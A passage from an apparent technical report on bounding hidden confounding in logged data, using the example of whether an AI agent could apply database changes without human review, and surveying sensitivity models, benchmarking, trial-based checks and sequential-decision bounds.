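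Other recent work extends the sharp bound or improves the predictive models used to estimate it. In *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025) derive an explicit formula for the bound when a policy chooses among more than two actions, which the company would need if it added review by an AI model as a third option. Earlier methods for learning such policies had to search for the worst weights and the best policy at the same time, which was unstable when some propensities were small. In the benchmark from *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, the most accurate bounds came from estimators whose predictive models used TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables.

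### Other limits on hidden confounding

Λ limits how strongly hidden factors can influence any single choice. An analyst can limit a different quantity instead, and the company's claims then have breakdown values on that quantity's scale.

| What the analyst limits | Claim A breaks down at | Claim B breaks down at |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of applying a change, relative to the average (Λ) | 3.5 | 2 |
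| Odds of applying one change, relative to another (Γ) | 3.7 | 2.04 |
| Probability of applying a change, relative to the average | 24 percentage points | 15 percentage points |
| Typical difference in make-up between held and applied changes | 36% | 14% |
| Failure rate of held changes, relative to applied ones | 3.5 times | 2 times |
| Share of held changes with hidden reasons behind them | 5.1% | 2.0% |

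The figures for Γ are close to those for Λ because outages are rare, so comparing a dangerous change with a harmless one is almost the same as comparing it with the average change. Rosenbaum's model fits studies that match cases in pairs or small groups, and Tan's fits estimates that weight records by propensity. The limit in the third row comes from Masten and Poirier, who bound the difference between probabilities instead of the ratio between odds. Engineers may find this limit easier to think about, since they can ask themselves whether they could have applied dangerous changes 16% of the time when they applied 40% of changes overall.

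The fourth row limits an average. Ishikawa and He (2023), in *Kernel Conditional Moment Constraints for Confounding Robust Inference*, recommend this kind of limit when hidden reasons matter a great deal in a few situations and very little elsewhere. A single Λ large enough for those few situations would be far too pessimistic about the rest. The table uses a simple version, the root-mean-square difference between how common each hidden kind is among held and among applied changes. This limit suits average downtime better than rare outages, because all of the permitted difference could fall on the 2% of changes that would fail. A root-mean-square difference of only 36% is then enough to make such changes 3.5 times as common in the held group as in the applied group.

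The analyst can instead limit outcomes directly, by assuming that held changes would have failed at most, say, three times as often as applied ones. This assumes nothing about how engineers chose which changes to apply. For a rare harm, the arithmetic is the same as for Λ, but the limit rests on a different judgement. It fits when experts know more about the cases than about the people who handled them. It can also hold when engineers never applied some dangerous kind of change, a situation that no finite Λ covers. *Vector incremental treatment effects* (Agniel, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) uses a limit of this type for several actions at once, in a study of how better routine care would change costs for 159,466 New York Medicaid patients with serious mental illness.

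The last row limits how many cases hidden reasons affected, but not how strongly. Bonvini and Kennedy developed this approach, which assumes no hidden confounding for most of the population and allows any amount for the rest. A simple version for the database assumes that engineers held most changes for reasons unrelated to risk, that 2% of those would have failed, and that the others might all have failed. Claim A then holds as long as those others make up no more than about 306 of the 6,000 changes. This version fits a company where a rota or a fixed rule decided most cases and engineers occasionally stepped in. If engineers used some judgement on every change, the share of affected cases is 100% and the method gives Manski's bound.

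Jun and Zincenko (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders*, object that analysts cannot easily judge whether a limit on odds is plausible, and instead limit the number of hidden types of case. In their basic model, outcomes within each type follow a bell curve, so the analyst can work out from the data how many curves there are under each action. The analyst does not know how to match the curves under one action to those under the other by type, and every possible matching gives a different average effect. In well-known data on a job-training programme, between two and four types fit. With two types, only two values of the average effect were possible, and with three or more the method gave a version of Manski's range. The approach needs an outcome detailed enough to separate the curves, so it could help with minutes of downtime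 but not with a record of only whether an outage happened.

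## Deciding how much hidden confounding to allow for

Given the log, claim A (the agent's outage risk is below 5%) is guaranteed only if Λ is below 3.5, and claim B (the agent does no worse than the engineers) only if Λ is at most 2. These breakdown values support the claims only if stronger hidden confounding is implausible. The company cannot judge that from the log, so it needs evidence from other records, past experiments or the engineers.

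### Comparing hidden factors with recorded ones

*Benchmarking* uses the recorded factors to gauge how strong the hidden ones might be. The 10,000 changes are alike in everything recorded, so the company must use its wider log, which covers many kinds of change. An analyst fits a model that predicts, from all the recorded factors, how likely engineers were to apply each change at once. She then refits the model without one factor, such as how busy the target table is. If the full model gives a change a 40% chance and the reduced model gives it 62.5%, the odds have been multiplied by 2.5, from 2:3 to 5:3. She repeats this for every change and every factor.

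Suppose table traffic is the strongest factor and changes the odds 2.5-fold. With Λ at 2.5, the action risk could be as high as 3.8%. Claim A would still hold with a hidden factor that strong, even allowing for sampling error, but Claim B would not, because 3.8% is above the engineers' own outage rate of 3.2%.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, used this procedure with records of 3,826 American children to decide which of them should attend Head Start, a federal preschool programme for low-income families. Family income moved the odds most, by a factor of 3.6, followed by the mother's score on an aptitude test (2.55), so they set Λ to 3.6. The marginal model requires this limit to hold for every child, but each factor's figure is a 95th percentile across children, so income moved the odds by more than 3.6 for some of them. The exact value mattered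 little in this case. The best policy sent nobody to Head Start when they assumed no hidden confounding, but it sent a clearly disadvantaged group for every Λ they tried from 1.5 to 4.

A hidden factor can easily be stronger than every recorded one, because a log mostly holds what software can record automatically, and engineers use their own judgement where that information is insufficient. In the triage world, the hidden factor has a Λ of 4, well above the benchmark. Hidden factors can also act together, and two that each moved the odds 2.5-fold could jointly move them more than sixfold. *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) explains that benchmarking in the marginal model assumes that leaving out the hidden factor causes the same worst-case error for an individual as leaving out the recorded one. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means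 from Aggregate Data* (2025) adds that a benchmark implies no limit on the real confounder unless the analyst makes the strong assumption that hidden and recorded factors are interchangeable.

The release of a Windows feature provided a rare check on this assumption. In December 2022, Microsoft switched the feature on for a random set of computers, while other users could turn it on themselves. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) compares the two groups. The feature targeted one performance outcome, which the public data do not identify. Among users who chose for themselves, the best estimates showed the probability of that outcome falling by 54%, but the experiment showed a fall of 43%. Young and Dillon used total device usage as the benchmark for hidden confounding, having measured its strength on a second, more general outcome.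 A hidden factor that strong would have moved the estimate by about one percentage point, but the actual error was 11 points.

On the second outcome, the adjusted estimate matched the experiment, but the same analysis rated it fragile because the effect was so small that a factor like device usage could have erased it. Young and Dillon point out that the usual check tests only whether a hidden factor could reduce the effect to zero. They recommend also testing against a value that matters for the decision, such as the cost of the action, and checking how well the recorded factors predict the outcome. For the targeted outcome, among computers with the feature on, a model using all the recorded factors did barely better than guessing, so those factors are a poor guide to how strong a hidden one could be.

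### Building the benchmark into the model

Analysts usually compute a benchmark after the sensitivity analysis and then compare the two numbers. McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024), in *Calibrated sensitivity models*, make it part of the assumption:

$$U \le k\,M,$$

where $U$ is the strength of hidden confounding, $M$ is the strength of measured confounding and $k$ is a multiple that the analyst sets. (They write Γ for $k$.) One of their models measures both strengths by the logarithm of the odds ratio. If the company did the same with its benchmark of 2.5, Λ would be $2.5^k$. Claim A would then break down at a $k$ of 1.37 and claim B at 0.76.

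The 2.5 is an estimate, and a calibrated model includes its sampling error in the final interval. Including it can widen or narrow the interval, because the benchmark and the estimated effect come from the same records and their errors can add up or partly cancel.

The meaning of $k$ depends on how the analyst defines $M$. Leaving out one factor at a time understates any factor that has a near-duplicate in the log, because the duplicate stands in for it in the model. Leaving out similar factors as a group avoids this. McClean and colleagues also warn that someone could choose a definition that makes the breakdown value look large. Suppose five recorded factors multiply the odds by 2.5, 1.5, 1.3, 1.2 and 1.1. Claim A breaks down at 1.37 times the recorded confounding if that is measured by the strongest factor, but at 3.4 times if it is measured by the average of the five logarithms.

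Poor records have a similar effect. If the recorded factors hardly influenced the engineers, $M$ is close to zero, and even a large $k$ allows for almost no hidden confounding. An agent would therefore be easier to approve if the company had logged only trivial facts.

Some older measures also express hidden confounding as a multiple of recorded confounding, and researchers read a value of 1 as "equally strong". *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) shows that for the most popular of these measures, equal strength usually doesn't produce a value of 1. Researchers who use 1 as the benchmark will therefore generally misjudge how robust their results are.

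### What a randomised trial can reveal

De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden yet quantifiable*, use a randomised trial to find a lower bound on the strength of confounding in a separate set of non-randomised records. For a given Λ, they compute the range of average effects that the records allow among the kinds of people the trial covered. If the trial's estimate lies outside that range by more than sampling error can explain, the true Λ must be larger. They raise Λ from 1 until the trial's estimate fits. In large samples, the final value exceeds the true one at most 5% of the time.

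The company could apply the same reasoning to the limited experiment on 4,500 of the held changes. In the triage world, that experiment shows the action risk is at least 4.1%. Sampling error aside, a risk that high is consistent with the log only if Λ is at least 2.75, so the engineers' hidden reasons must have been stronger than the benchmark of 2.5. But the true Λ in that world is 4, and anyone who mistook 2.75 for an estimate of it would see that it is below 3.5 and approve an agent that causes outages 5.6% of the time. Because the true Λ may always be higher, a lower bound can only count against a safety claim.

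De Bartolomeis and colleagues tested their method on the Women's Health Initiative, a large US study of hormone replacement therapy that had a randomised and a non-randomised part. The non-randomised part suggested that the therapy protected women against heart disease and stroke, but the randomised part suggested the opposite. Researchers later traced much of the conflict to the time since a woman had started the therapy, which the first analyses had left out. The table compares the lower bound with the breakdown value, which here is the smallest Λ at which the non-randomised records no longer show whether the therapy helps or harms.

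| Outcome and patients | Breakdown value | Lower bound on Λ |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, all patients | 1.164 | 1.224 |
| Heart disease, no previous therapy | 1.017 | 1.009 |
| Stroke, all patients | 1.172 | 1.207 |
| Stroke, no previous therapy | 1.017 | 1.052 |

When all patients are included, the lower bound exceeds the breakdown value for both diseases, so the records cannot support a conclusion about either. Among women who had not used the therapy before, the method still flagged the result for stroke but not the one for heart disease, which fits experts' suspicion that other hidden factors affect stroke. These values of Λ are small, since a Λ of 1.22 can raise a 50% chance of treatment only to 55%.

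The lower bound can be far below the true Λ. With unlimited data, it equals the true Λ if the hidden factor completely determines the outcomes, and it drops to 1 if the factor is unrelated to them. A factor that doesn't affect one outcome doesn't bias the risk estimate for that outcome, but it may bias the estimate for another. For example, engineers' private knowledge might barely predict brief outages but predict data loss very well, so we could infer little about data loss from a low bound in a trial of outages.

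The method also assumes that people who look alike in the records respond to the action in the same way in both datasets. If they don't, it wrongly counts the difference as confounding. It cannot detect biases that cancel out on average, and it provides no information about kinds of case that the trial left out. *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (2025) describes newer methods that search automatically for subgroups in which a trial and a non-randomised study disagree. It also describes work by Fawkes and colleagues on the basic limits of using trials to validate such studies.

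### Outcomes the action cannot affect

A *negative control* is an outcome that the action cannot influence. One example is whether the target table was involved in an outage in the week before a change, when nobody had yet applied or reviewed that change. Suppose the table had been involved in such an outage for 1% of the applied changes and 3% of the held ones. With thousands of changes, a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the engineers must have tended to hold changes to tables that were already fragile.

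A negative control can reveal only those hidden causes that also affect the control. A fragile table would affect the rate of earlier outages, but a mistake in the change itself would not. Equal rates would therefore not rule out confounding in the log.

With many negative controls, an analyst can estimate how large the bias tends to be and correct for it, which statisticians call *empirical calibration*. *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data* (Wu, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) shows why other approaches fail. Suppose a researcher has one experiment and many non-randomised studies of the same effect. If she knows nothing about the studies' biases, the studies cannot improve on the experiment. They would help if their biases averaged zero, but there is usually no reason to believe that. If she tries to learn the average bias from the studies, her estimate of the effect stays exactly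 the same as the experiment's, because the studies show only the sum of the effect and the average bias. Her calculated uncertainty shrinks anyway, so she becomes more confident without good reason. A company that pooled logs from ten teams would be in the same position if all ten teams held the difficult changes.

Comparisons whose true effect is zero solve this problem, because any effect they show is bias or sampling error. Writing $y_k$ for the estimate from the $k$-th such comparison and $b_k$ for its bias, the model is

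$$y_k = b_k + \text{sampling error}, \qquad b_k \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \gamma^2).$$

The analyst estimates the average bias $\mu$ and its spread $\gamma$, then subtracts $\mu$ from the estimate she cares about and widens the interval to allow for $\gamma$. Suppose the company compares applied and held changes on 30 outcomes that neither action can affect, so the true risk ratio for each is 1. Once the analyst has allowed for sampling error, the biased ratios centre on 0.7, and 95% of them lie between 0.4 and 1.2. The logged ratio for outages is 0.5. Dividing it by 0.7 gives 0.71, with an interval from about 0.4 to 1.3, so she could no longer tell from the log whether skipping review lowers the outage risk.

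Wu and colleagues tested the method on partly simulated data from a water-use experiment, where it gave more precise estimates than the experiment alone. The method assumes that the biases in the negative controls come from the same population as the bias in question. This is doubtful for the database, because engineers hold a change when they fear it will cause an outage, and outcomes that the change cannot affect play little part in that decision. Their selection probably distorts the outage comparison more than it distorts the controls, which would make the correction too small.

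### How far off past studies have been

Medical researchers have often compared non-randomised studies with trials of the same question. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, reviewed 106 pairs in which researchers had used non-randomised data, mostly existing health records, to imitate a trial. On average, the imitations' results were close to the trials', with a pooled ratio of 0.97 (95% interval 0.92 to 1.03). In 83% of pairs, the two results were within a factor of 1.43 of each other. The correlation was moderate overall, at 0.58, and rose to 0.83 among the 62 pairs in which the imitation closely followed the trial's design.

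*Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies of Pharmacological Interventions* (Salcher-Konrad, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) covered 346 questions about drugs and included non-randomised studies of every kind. Again there was no clear bias on average, with a ratio of 0.95. For 35% of the questions, however, the two kinds of study gave odds ratios that differed at least twofold. Many of the studies were small, and the disagreement was larger than chance could explain for 15.6% of the questions. The logarithm of the ratio varied between questions with a standard deviation of 0.26. If this variation follows a bell curve, the ratio would lie between about 0.57 and 1.58 for 95% of questions. *Evaluating agreement between individual nutrition randomised controlled trials and cohort studies* used 54 comparisons and gave a similar range for a new comparison, 0.64 to 1.56.

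Claim A fails only if the action risk is at least 2.5 times the logged 2%. Claim B fails at anything above 1.6 times. On the medical evidence alone, claim A looks fairly safe and claim B is in some doubt. But the medical figures describe errors in the ratio between two treatments, whereas the company's claims concern the risk of one action. Medical researchers also adjust for many recorded patient characteristics, and the company has none left to adjust for. An average bias near zero also offers little reassurance when the company has good reason to expect bias in one direction. Even in medicine, the average hides errors in opposite directions. In the review by Wang and colleagues, the imitations gave ratios about 24% lower than the trials for blood clots and 20% higher for respiratory outcomes, though few pairs covered either.

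Comparisons in medicine may also make non-randomised studies look more accurate than they are. In that review, every study imitating a trial came after the trial was published, so the researchers could know what answer to expect, and only 35% of the studies had a public protocol or registration. Salcher-Konrad and colleagues examined 146 questions for which a non-randomised study came out before the first trial. For 21.2% of these questions, the non-randomised and trial results differed by more than chance could explain.

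Bias depends heavily on whether the records contain the information the decision-makers used. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (2026) finds that estimates for job-training programmes were about as reliable as experiments when the data included large samples and detailed earnings histories, which are directly relevant to who enrols. It contrasts these estimates with a 2023 study of Facebook advertising, in which similar methods were substantially biased because Facebook targeted the ads using bidding information that the researchers did not have. The database log resembles the Facebook case because it records none of the engineers' reasons.

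### Matching Λ to an instrument

Jin and colleagues used a different source of evidence, a lottery that decided which of 9,223 applicants were eligible for a US job-training programme. About 23% did not act as assigned, so participation was partly a matter of choice. Using eligibility as an instrument gives a lower bound on the benefit of training that holds however applicants made that choice. Jin and colleagues raised Λ until the marginal model's lower bound was no higher than the instrument's for 80% of the people in the sample. This gave a Λ of 2.5 for the benefit of training, and 4.5 when they matched the bounds on earnings with and without training separately.

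At those values, the method assigned training to few people. A policy designed to maximise the guaranteed improvement over no training assigned it to almost nobody once Λ reached 1.5. A policy designed to maximise worst-case earnings assigned it to only about 4.6% of people once Λ reached 2.5.

This procedure mostly measures how uninformative the instrument is. In the database example, the duty teams' records cap the action risk at 41.6%, and the marginal model's bound reaches that level only at Λ = 34. A less informative instrument would give a larger Λ, whatever the engineers did. If the instrument is valid, the matched Λ is at least conservative, but the company could then use the 41.6% directly. Matching is useful only for applying the result to cases the instrument does not cover, and the company would need a reason to believe that engineers selected those cases in a similar way.

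### Asking the people who made the choices

Papers on these methods often leave the final choice to domain experts. Hess and colleagues say only that it can come from domain knowledge or data-driven heuristics. Jin and colleagues call the choice an important unresolved issue and recommend looking at a range of values.

Researchers disagree about whether a limit on confounding needs a real-world meaning. Jun and Zincenko attribute to Rosenbaum and to Masten and Poirier the view that it does not always need one, because it is enough that the assumption of no confounding might be false for some reason. Jun and Zincenko reject this view because a limit without a clear meaning is hard to judge, and they object to limits on odds for the same reason. The view is adequate for showing how a result changes as Λ grows. But a company that has to approve or refuse an agent must also decide which values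 of Λ it believes, so it needs a question that its engineers can answer.

Few engineers could say by what factor their private reasons shifted the odds. But they could probably estimate how many of every 100 dangerous changes (those that would cause an outage if applied at once) they would have applied at once. If the 80 applied changes that failed were 20% of all dangerous changes, there were 400 dangerous changes in total and the action risk is 4%.

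| Dangerous changes applied at once, out of 100 | Action risk | Equivalent Λ | Claims that hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.7% | 1.6 | A and B |
| 20 | 4% | 2.7 | A only |
| 10 | 8% | 6 | Neither |
| 5 | 16% | 12.7 | Neither |

Claim B fails if the answer is below 25, and claim A fails if it is 16 or lower. Nobody should tell the engineers these thresholds before they answer, and ideally nobody should have computed them yet. The company should ask each engineer separately, so that a senior colleague's guess doesn't sway the others. It helps if they first list what they looked at that the log doesn't record, and recall some changes they held and some they wrongly let through. They should then give the lowest and highest plausible numbers and a best guess, and the company should store the answers with a date.

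These answers can be wrong in predictable ways. People may remember the bad changes they caught better than the ones they missed, which would make their number too low and the resulting risk estimate too high. Engineers also have a reason to give a high number if they want the agent to launch, or a low one if they want to keep human review. And they cannot report influences they never noticed. For instance, they may apply more changes during quiet hours, when a change is less likely to cause trouble.

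The company can partly test the answers. It could show engineers a mix of applied changes that failed and changes that went well, none of which they had handled, and ask which ones they would hold without telling them the outcomes. If they pick out most of the failures, private judgement is a strong hidden factor. The test probably understates their skill, because the original engineers had already held the changes that looked most dangerous. If a company's engineers are very perceptive, its log is especially weak evidence for replacing them.

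If the engineers' answers range from 12 to 30, the action risk could be anywhere from 2.7% to 6.7%, and someone has to decide whether the low answers are credible enough to block the agent. The engineers know best what they noticed, so they should supply the range. The agent's developers should not choose the value within it, because they benefit if the company assumes little confounding. How cautious to be depends on what an outage costs compared with a review, so the person accountable for outages should choose. That person should commit to a value, with reasons, before learning whether the claim passes.

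## Bounding risk over a sequence of actions

So far, each database change has been a separate case with a single decision. But an agent often takes many actions in one task, and early actions can affect how later ones turn out. Suppose the engineers also carry out migrations, each of ten changes in a fixed order, and decide whether to apply each change immediately or hold it for review. The company wants to know how migrations would go if an agent applied every change immediately.

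### How small biases multiply

Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, give an example in which the actions have no effect at all. In database terms, half of all databases are robust and half are fragile, and the log does not record which. Migrations always succeed on robust databases and always fail on fragile ones, whatever the engineers do. The engineers have a faint sense of the difference. They apply each change at once 59% of the time on a robust database and 41% of the time on a fragile one, so the odds differ by a factor Γ of 2. Among migrations in which they applied all $T$ changes at once, the ratio of successes to failures is

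$$\left(\frac{\sqrt{\Gamma}/(1+\sqrt{\Gamma})}{1/(1+\sqrt{\Gamma})}\right)^{T} = \Gamma^{T/2}.$$

This ratio is 1.4 for a single change and 32 for ten. A log of 10,000 migrations would contain about 25 in which the engineers applied every change at once, and about 24 of those would have succeeded. Applying every change at once therefore appears to succeed 97% of the time, and holding every change appears to succeed 3% of the time, although the true rate for both is 50%.

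The distortion can be even larger when the action is rare. If engineers seldom applied changes at once, the ratio of the two probabilities would be close to the odds ratio, and ten steps could multiply the bias by nearly $2^{10}$, or 1,024.

Long sequences also leave few relevant records. Only 25 of the 10,000 migrations applied every change at once, so Manski's calculation puts the success rate anywhere between 0.2% and almost 100%. To get a useful bound, the analyst has to assume something about when the hidden factor acts and how long it lasts.

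### One confounded decision

In some kinds of work, people use private judgement only once. Namkoong and colleagues describe hospitals where an expert makes the first treatment decision and staff then follow a protocol based on recorded measurements. They also describe financial firms where a person screens new clients for fraud and later decisions depend on logged data. The migrations would fit this pattern if an engineer decided how to handle the first change and a script handled the other nine according to recorded error rates. The bias would then enter only once and not multiply.

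To bound the result of a new policy from below, the analyst predicts the final result $y$ from what was on record at the confounded decision. She fits the prediction $f$ by minimising a lopsided squared error:

$$\ell_\Gamma(y-f) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}(y-f)^2 & \text{if } y \ge f,\\[2pt] \tfrac{\Gamma}{2}(y-f)^2 & \text{if } y < f.\end{cases}$$

When Γ is 1, this is ordinary regression and $f$ is the average result. When Γ is larger, results below the prediction get more weight, which lowers $f$ to the worst average that the limit on confounding allows. For a yes-or-no harm, this weighting multiplies the odds of harm by Γ, so a logged outage rate of 2% becomes 3.9% when Γ is 2. For cases where people took a different action at that decision, the analyst uses the worst-case figure, and for the rest, the actual results.

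To account for the new policy choosing differently at the other steps, she must also weight each logged episode by how likely the new policy was to take the recorded actions, relative to how likely the staff were. This ordinary reweighting is valid at those steps because hidden reasons did not affect the staff's choices there. The resulting bound is tight if the confounded decision came last, and valid but looser if it came earlier.

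Namkoong and colleagues tested the method on two medical simulations. The first used an existing simulator of sepsis patients, with five decisions per patient. Only the first decision, whether to give antibiotics, depended on a hidden factor, which stood for unrecorded illnesses that affect recovery. The test compared always giving antibiotics at the start with never giving them, with near-perfect care afterwards in both cases. Always giving them was better in the simulator, but standard estimates exaggerated the benefit.

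With a true Γ of 2, the new bounds still showed that antibiotics were better, but a simpler bound, which multiplies or divides each result by Γ, was too wide to show this. The researchers then raised the true Γ to 5, so that simulated doctors gave antibiotics to 69% of one hidden group and 31% of the other. The new bounds showed that antibiotics were better up to an assumed Γ of 5.6, just above the true value, while the simpler bound stopped showing this at 1.75.

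The second simulation, modelled on a real randomised trial, concerned children with autism who speak very little. Children began with either language training from a therapist or a speech device. At week 12, clinicians could add a device for children who had started with training. Devices were scarce, and clinicians tended to give them to children who seemed likely to benefit, for reasons they did not record. The simulation compared two policies. The first starts with training and adds a device for slow responders, and the second uses the device throughout. The first policy is worse in the simulator, but with a true Γ of only 2, standard estimates ranked it better. The lower bound at a Γ of 2 correctly showed that confounding could explain its whole apparent advantage.

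A bound that assumes only one confounded decision is too optimistic if people also used private judgement at later steps. A claim that fails under this bound would also fail with more confounded decisions, but a claim that passes might not hold with more. Namkoong and colleagues could not extend the method to even a handful of confounded decisions, because the worst-case search is then no longer convex and their technique does not apply. They also found that beyond about ten steps, too few logged episodes resembled the new policy to give reliable estimates.

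### A fresh hidden factor at each step

Hidden factors may influence every decision but change each time. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (Bruns-Smith, 2021) gives the example of a central bank reacting to oil price shocks, which could plausibly be independent from one quarter to the next. For the migrations, the hidden factor might be a burst of traffic that an engineer notices just before applying a change.

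If the hidden factor is *memoryless* in this way, the analyst can deal with confounding one step at a time. She works backwards from the last step, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a *Bellman update* computes the value of an action from its immediate reward plus the value of the situation that follows. A *robust Bellman update* uses the worst average that Λ allows in place of the logged average. Let $Y$ be the immediate reward plus the worst-case value of the next situation, and let $p$ be the propensity. The worst-case value of the action is

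$$\alpha \times (\text{average } Y) + (1-\alpha)\times\left(\text{average of the worst } \tfrac{1}{1+\Lambda} \text{ of } Y\right), \qquad \alpha = p + \frac{1-p}{\Lambda}.$$

This applies the sharp bound for a single decision at every step. Suppose each change in a migration has the same logged outage rate (2%) and propensity (0.4) as before, and that hidden factors are drawn anew for each change.

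| Λ | Highest outage risk per change | Highest chance of at least one outage in ten changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 18% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 28% |
| 3.5 | 5% | 40% |

The allowance for confounding grows over the ten changes, but not necessarily exponentially. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) examines this growth in a simple system where each state is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus random noise. There, the allowance rises only with the logarithm of Λ. It grows in proportion to the number of steps if disturbances fade, but it can grow exponentially if each disturbance makes the next one larger.

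Much of this precision comes from assuming that the hidden factors at each step do not depend on those at earlier steps. Bruns-Smith compared his bounds with those of Namkoong and colleagues, which do not require that assumption, on four simulated problems with confounding only at the first step. In one problem, a policy was worth 0.70 if there was no confounding, his lower bound was 0.40, and theirs was 0.03. In another, the three figures were −15.7, −16.0 and −64.5. Some of the gap arises because the two methods define the strength of confounding differently, but two of Namkoong and colleagues' four bounds remained unusable when he set the strength to the same number in both methods.

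The assumption can fail even when nobody's choices were biased. Suppose each unreviewed change leaves slight damage that the log does not record, and the next review repairs all of it. Each unreviewed change since the last review then adds one percentage point to the outage risk of the next unreviewed change. If engineers skip 40% of reviews at random, their unreviewed changes cause outages about 0.6% of the time. An agent that skips all ten reviews would cause outages in 4.5% of its changes. Because the engineers chose at random, Λ is 1 and the robust update makes no allowance for this difference. Bruns-Smith makes the more general point that a lasting hidden factor can bias many standard methods even on data from a randomised trial.

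### Checking for memory in the log

The damage in this example can be detected in the log, because the outage risk depends on earlier actions that the log records. Bruns-Smith and Zhou use this kind of dependence to test whether hidden factors are memoryless. A recorded process is *Markovian* if the present situation and action predict what happens next as well as the full history does. They prove that, under some technical conditions, the recorded process is Markovian exactly when the hidden factors are memoryless. One condition rules out hidden influences that happen to cancel in the log.

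The analyst can check whether including the previous step improves predictions of the next situation. If it does, she treats that step as part of the present situation and tests again with the step before it. Each added step makes closely matching cases rarer, which limits how many she can add. A test may also find no improvement because it has too little data.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou simulated a hidden factor that usually stays the same from one step to the next. An aggressive treatment helps in one hidden state and harms in the other, and doctors who can see the state use the treatment more often when it helps. Over five steps, always giving a moderate treatment scores 0 and always giving the aggressive one scores −2.5. A standard method trained on 4,000 simulated patients always chose the aggressive treatment and scored −2.34 in the test runs. The robust method with Λ set to 3 scored −1.86,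 and −1.64 when it also used the previous recorded state. Both scores were still well below 0, even though the true Λ was no more than about 2.

They also applied the method to real intensive-care records from MIMIC-III, a US hospital database, covering the first 72 hours after the onset of sepsis. The policy chose among 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). It earned 1 point if the patient left hospital and lost 1 if the patient died. In the test, the previous two states helped to predict the next one, and adding a third or fourth gave no detectable gain, so the researchers included two.

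When Bruns-Smith and Zhou benchmarked Λ against the recorded factors, the odds of treatment moved at most 1.42-fold in 90% of cases and at most 2.48-fold in 99%. They showed policies for Λ at 1.5 and 2.5 without choosing between them. These policies gave fluids alone to fewer patients, and vasopressors to more, than the policy that ignores confounding. This agrees with some clinical research on the risks of too much fluid, but no one can tell from the records whether the new policies would save lives, and Bruns-Smith and Zhou do not offer them as medical advice. Their bounds are also wider than necessary when there are more than two possible actions. Still, unlike the intervals for the ICU-Sepsis benchmark, the bounds allow for confounding in common treatments.

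### Learning from a demonstrator who sees more

An analyst can drop Λ and assume the worst whenever the log does not show an action's result. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) does this with Causal-DQN, a version of DQN, a neural-network method for learning to play video games. The network learns a value for every action at each logged step. For the action the demonstrator took, it uses the actual reward and next situation, as usual. For every other action, it uses the lowest possible reward and the worst next situation found in a random sample. This is close to applying Manski's calculation at every step.

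The tests used twelve Atari games. The demonstrator, a skilled program, saw the full screen, while the learner saw the screen with some areas masked. In the table-tennis game Pong, the mask hid the opponent. The demonstrator hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so centre shots looked better in the records than they would be if played without regard to the opponent's position.

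On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, Causal-DQN averaged 1.04 across the games and beat the demonstrator in seven of them. The three standard versions averaged between 0.09 and 0.13. One of them learned by playing the masked games itself. It began to improve only after about three million steps, but the comparison stopped at one million.

These scores show that pessimistic learning can produce good policies, but they provide much less evidence about whether the method's lower bounds are valid or tight. The theory assumes that the hidden factor at each step is independent of earlier ones, but an opponent's position in Pong depends on its position in the previous frame.

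### A hidden factor that lasts

Fixed factors such as a patient's income, a patient's chronic illness or a database's fragility can influence every decision in an episode. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, propose bounds that they say cover both these factors and new ones that arise at each step. They consider processes that run indefinitely and measure a policy by its long-run average reward. Their method centers on the ratio of how often the new policy would visit each recorded situation to how often the old policy did. An analyst who knew these ratios could reweight the logged rewards to calculate the new policy's value.

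With hidden confounding, many sets of ratios fit the log. In each set, the new policy's visits to a situation must equal the flow into it from other situations, and the old policy's hidden propensities must stay within the limits set by Λ. Checking one candidate set is a linear programme. Finding the set with the worst value is a much harder, non-convex problem, which Kallus and Zhou solve approximately by moving step by step towards worse values. If the search stops before it reaches the worst case, the reported range is too narrow.

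The method also requires each situation's ratio to be the same for every value of the hidden factor. This is doubtful when the factor is fixed and changes how cases respond to the new policy. Suppose robust databases spend 1% of their time in a degraded state whether engineers or the agent run them, while fragile ones spend 5% under the engineers and 15% under the agent. The ratio is 1 for robust databases and 3 for fragile ones, so the condition fails. Bruns-Smith interprets the condition as assuming that hidden factors are drawn afresh at each step, and considers lasting ones a much harder and largely unsolved problem.

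Lally, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models*, ask which treatments would have been best for one particular patient, given what happened to that patient. They allow for a fixed hidden factor and use a parameter Δ to cap how far it can change the odds of moving from one state to the next. They place no limit on how it influenced past decisions. The worst case can differ at every step, as if the hidden factor could change its effect each time, so the resulting value is a cautious lower bound.

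They tested this on the same sepsis simulator that Namkoong and colleagues used, with diabetes hidden from the method. A fifth of the simulated patients were diabetic. They benchmarked Δ against the recorded vital sign with the largest effect. For ten diabetic patients who had received poor treatment, the method projected an average gain of 3.4 points on a scale where death scores −10 and discharge scores +10. The actual gain was 7.4. For ten patients without diabetes, it projected a loss of 0.5, and the actual result was a gain of 5.0. Results varied widely between patients, with spreads of 7 to 11 points. The method took the average transition probabilities from the simulator. An analyst with a real log would have to estimate them from confounded records, a problem that Δ does not address.

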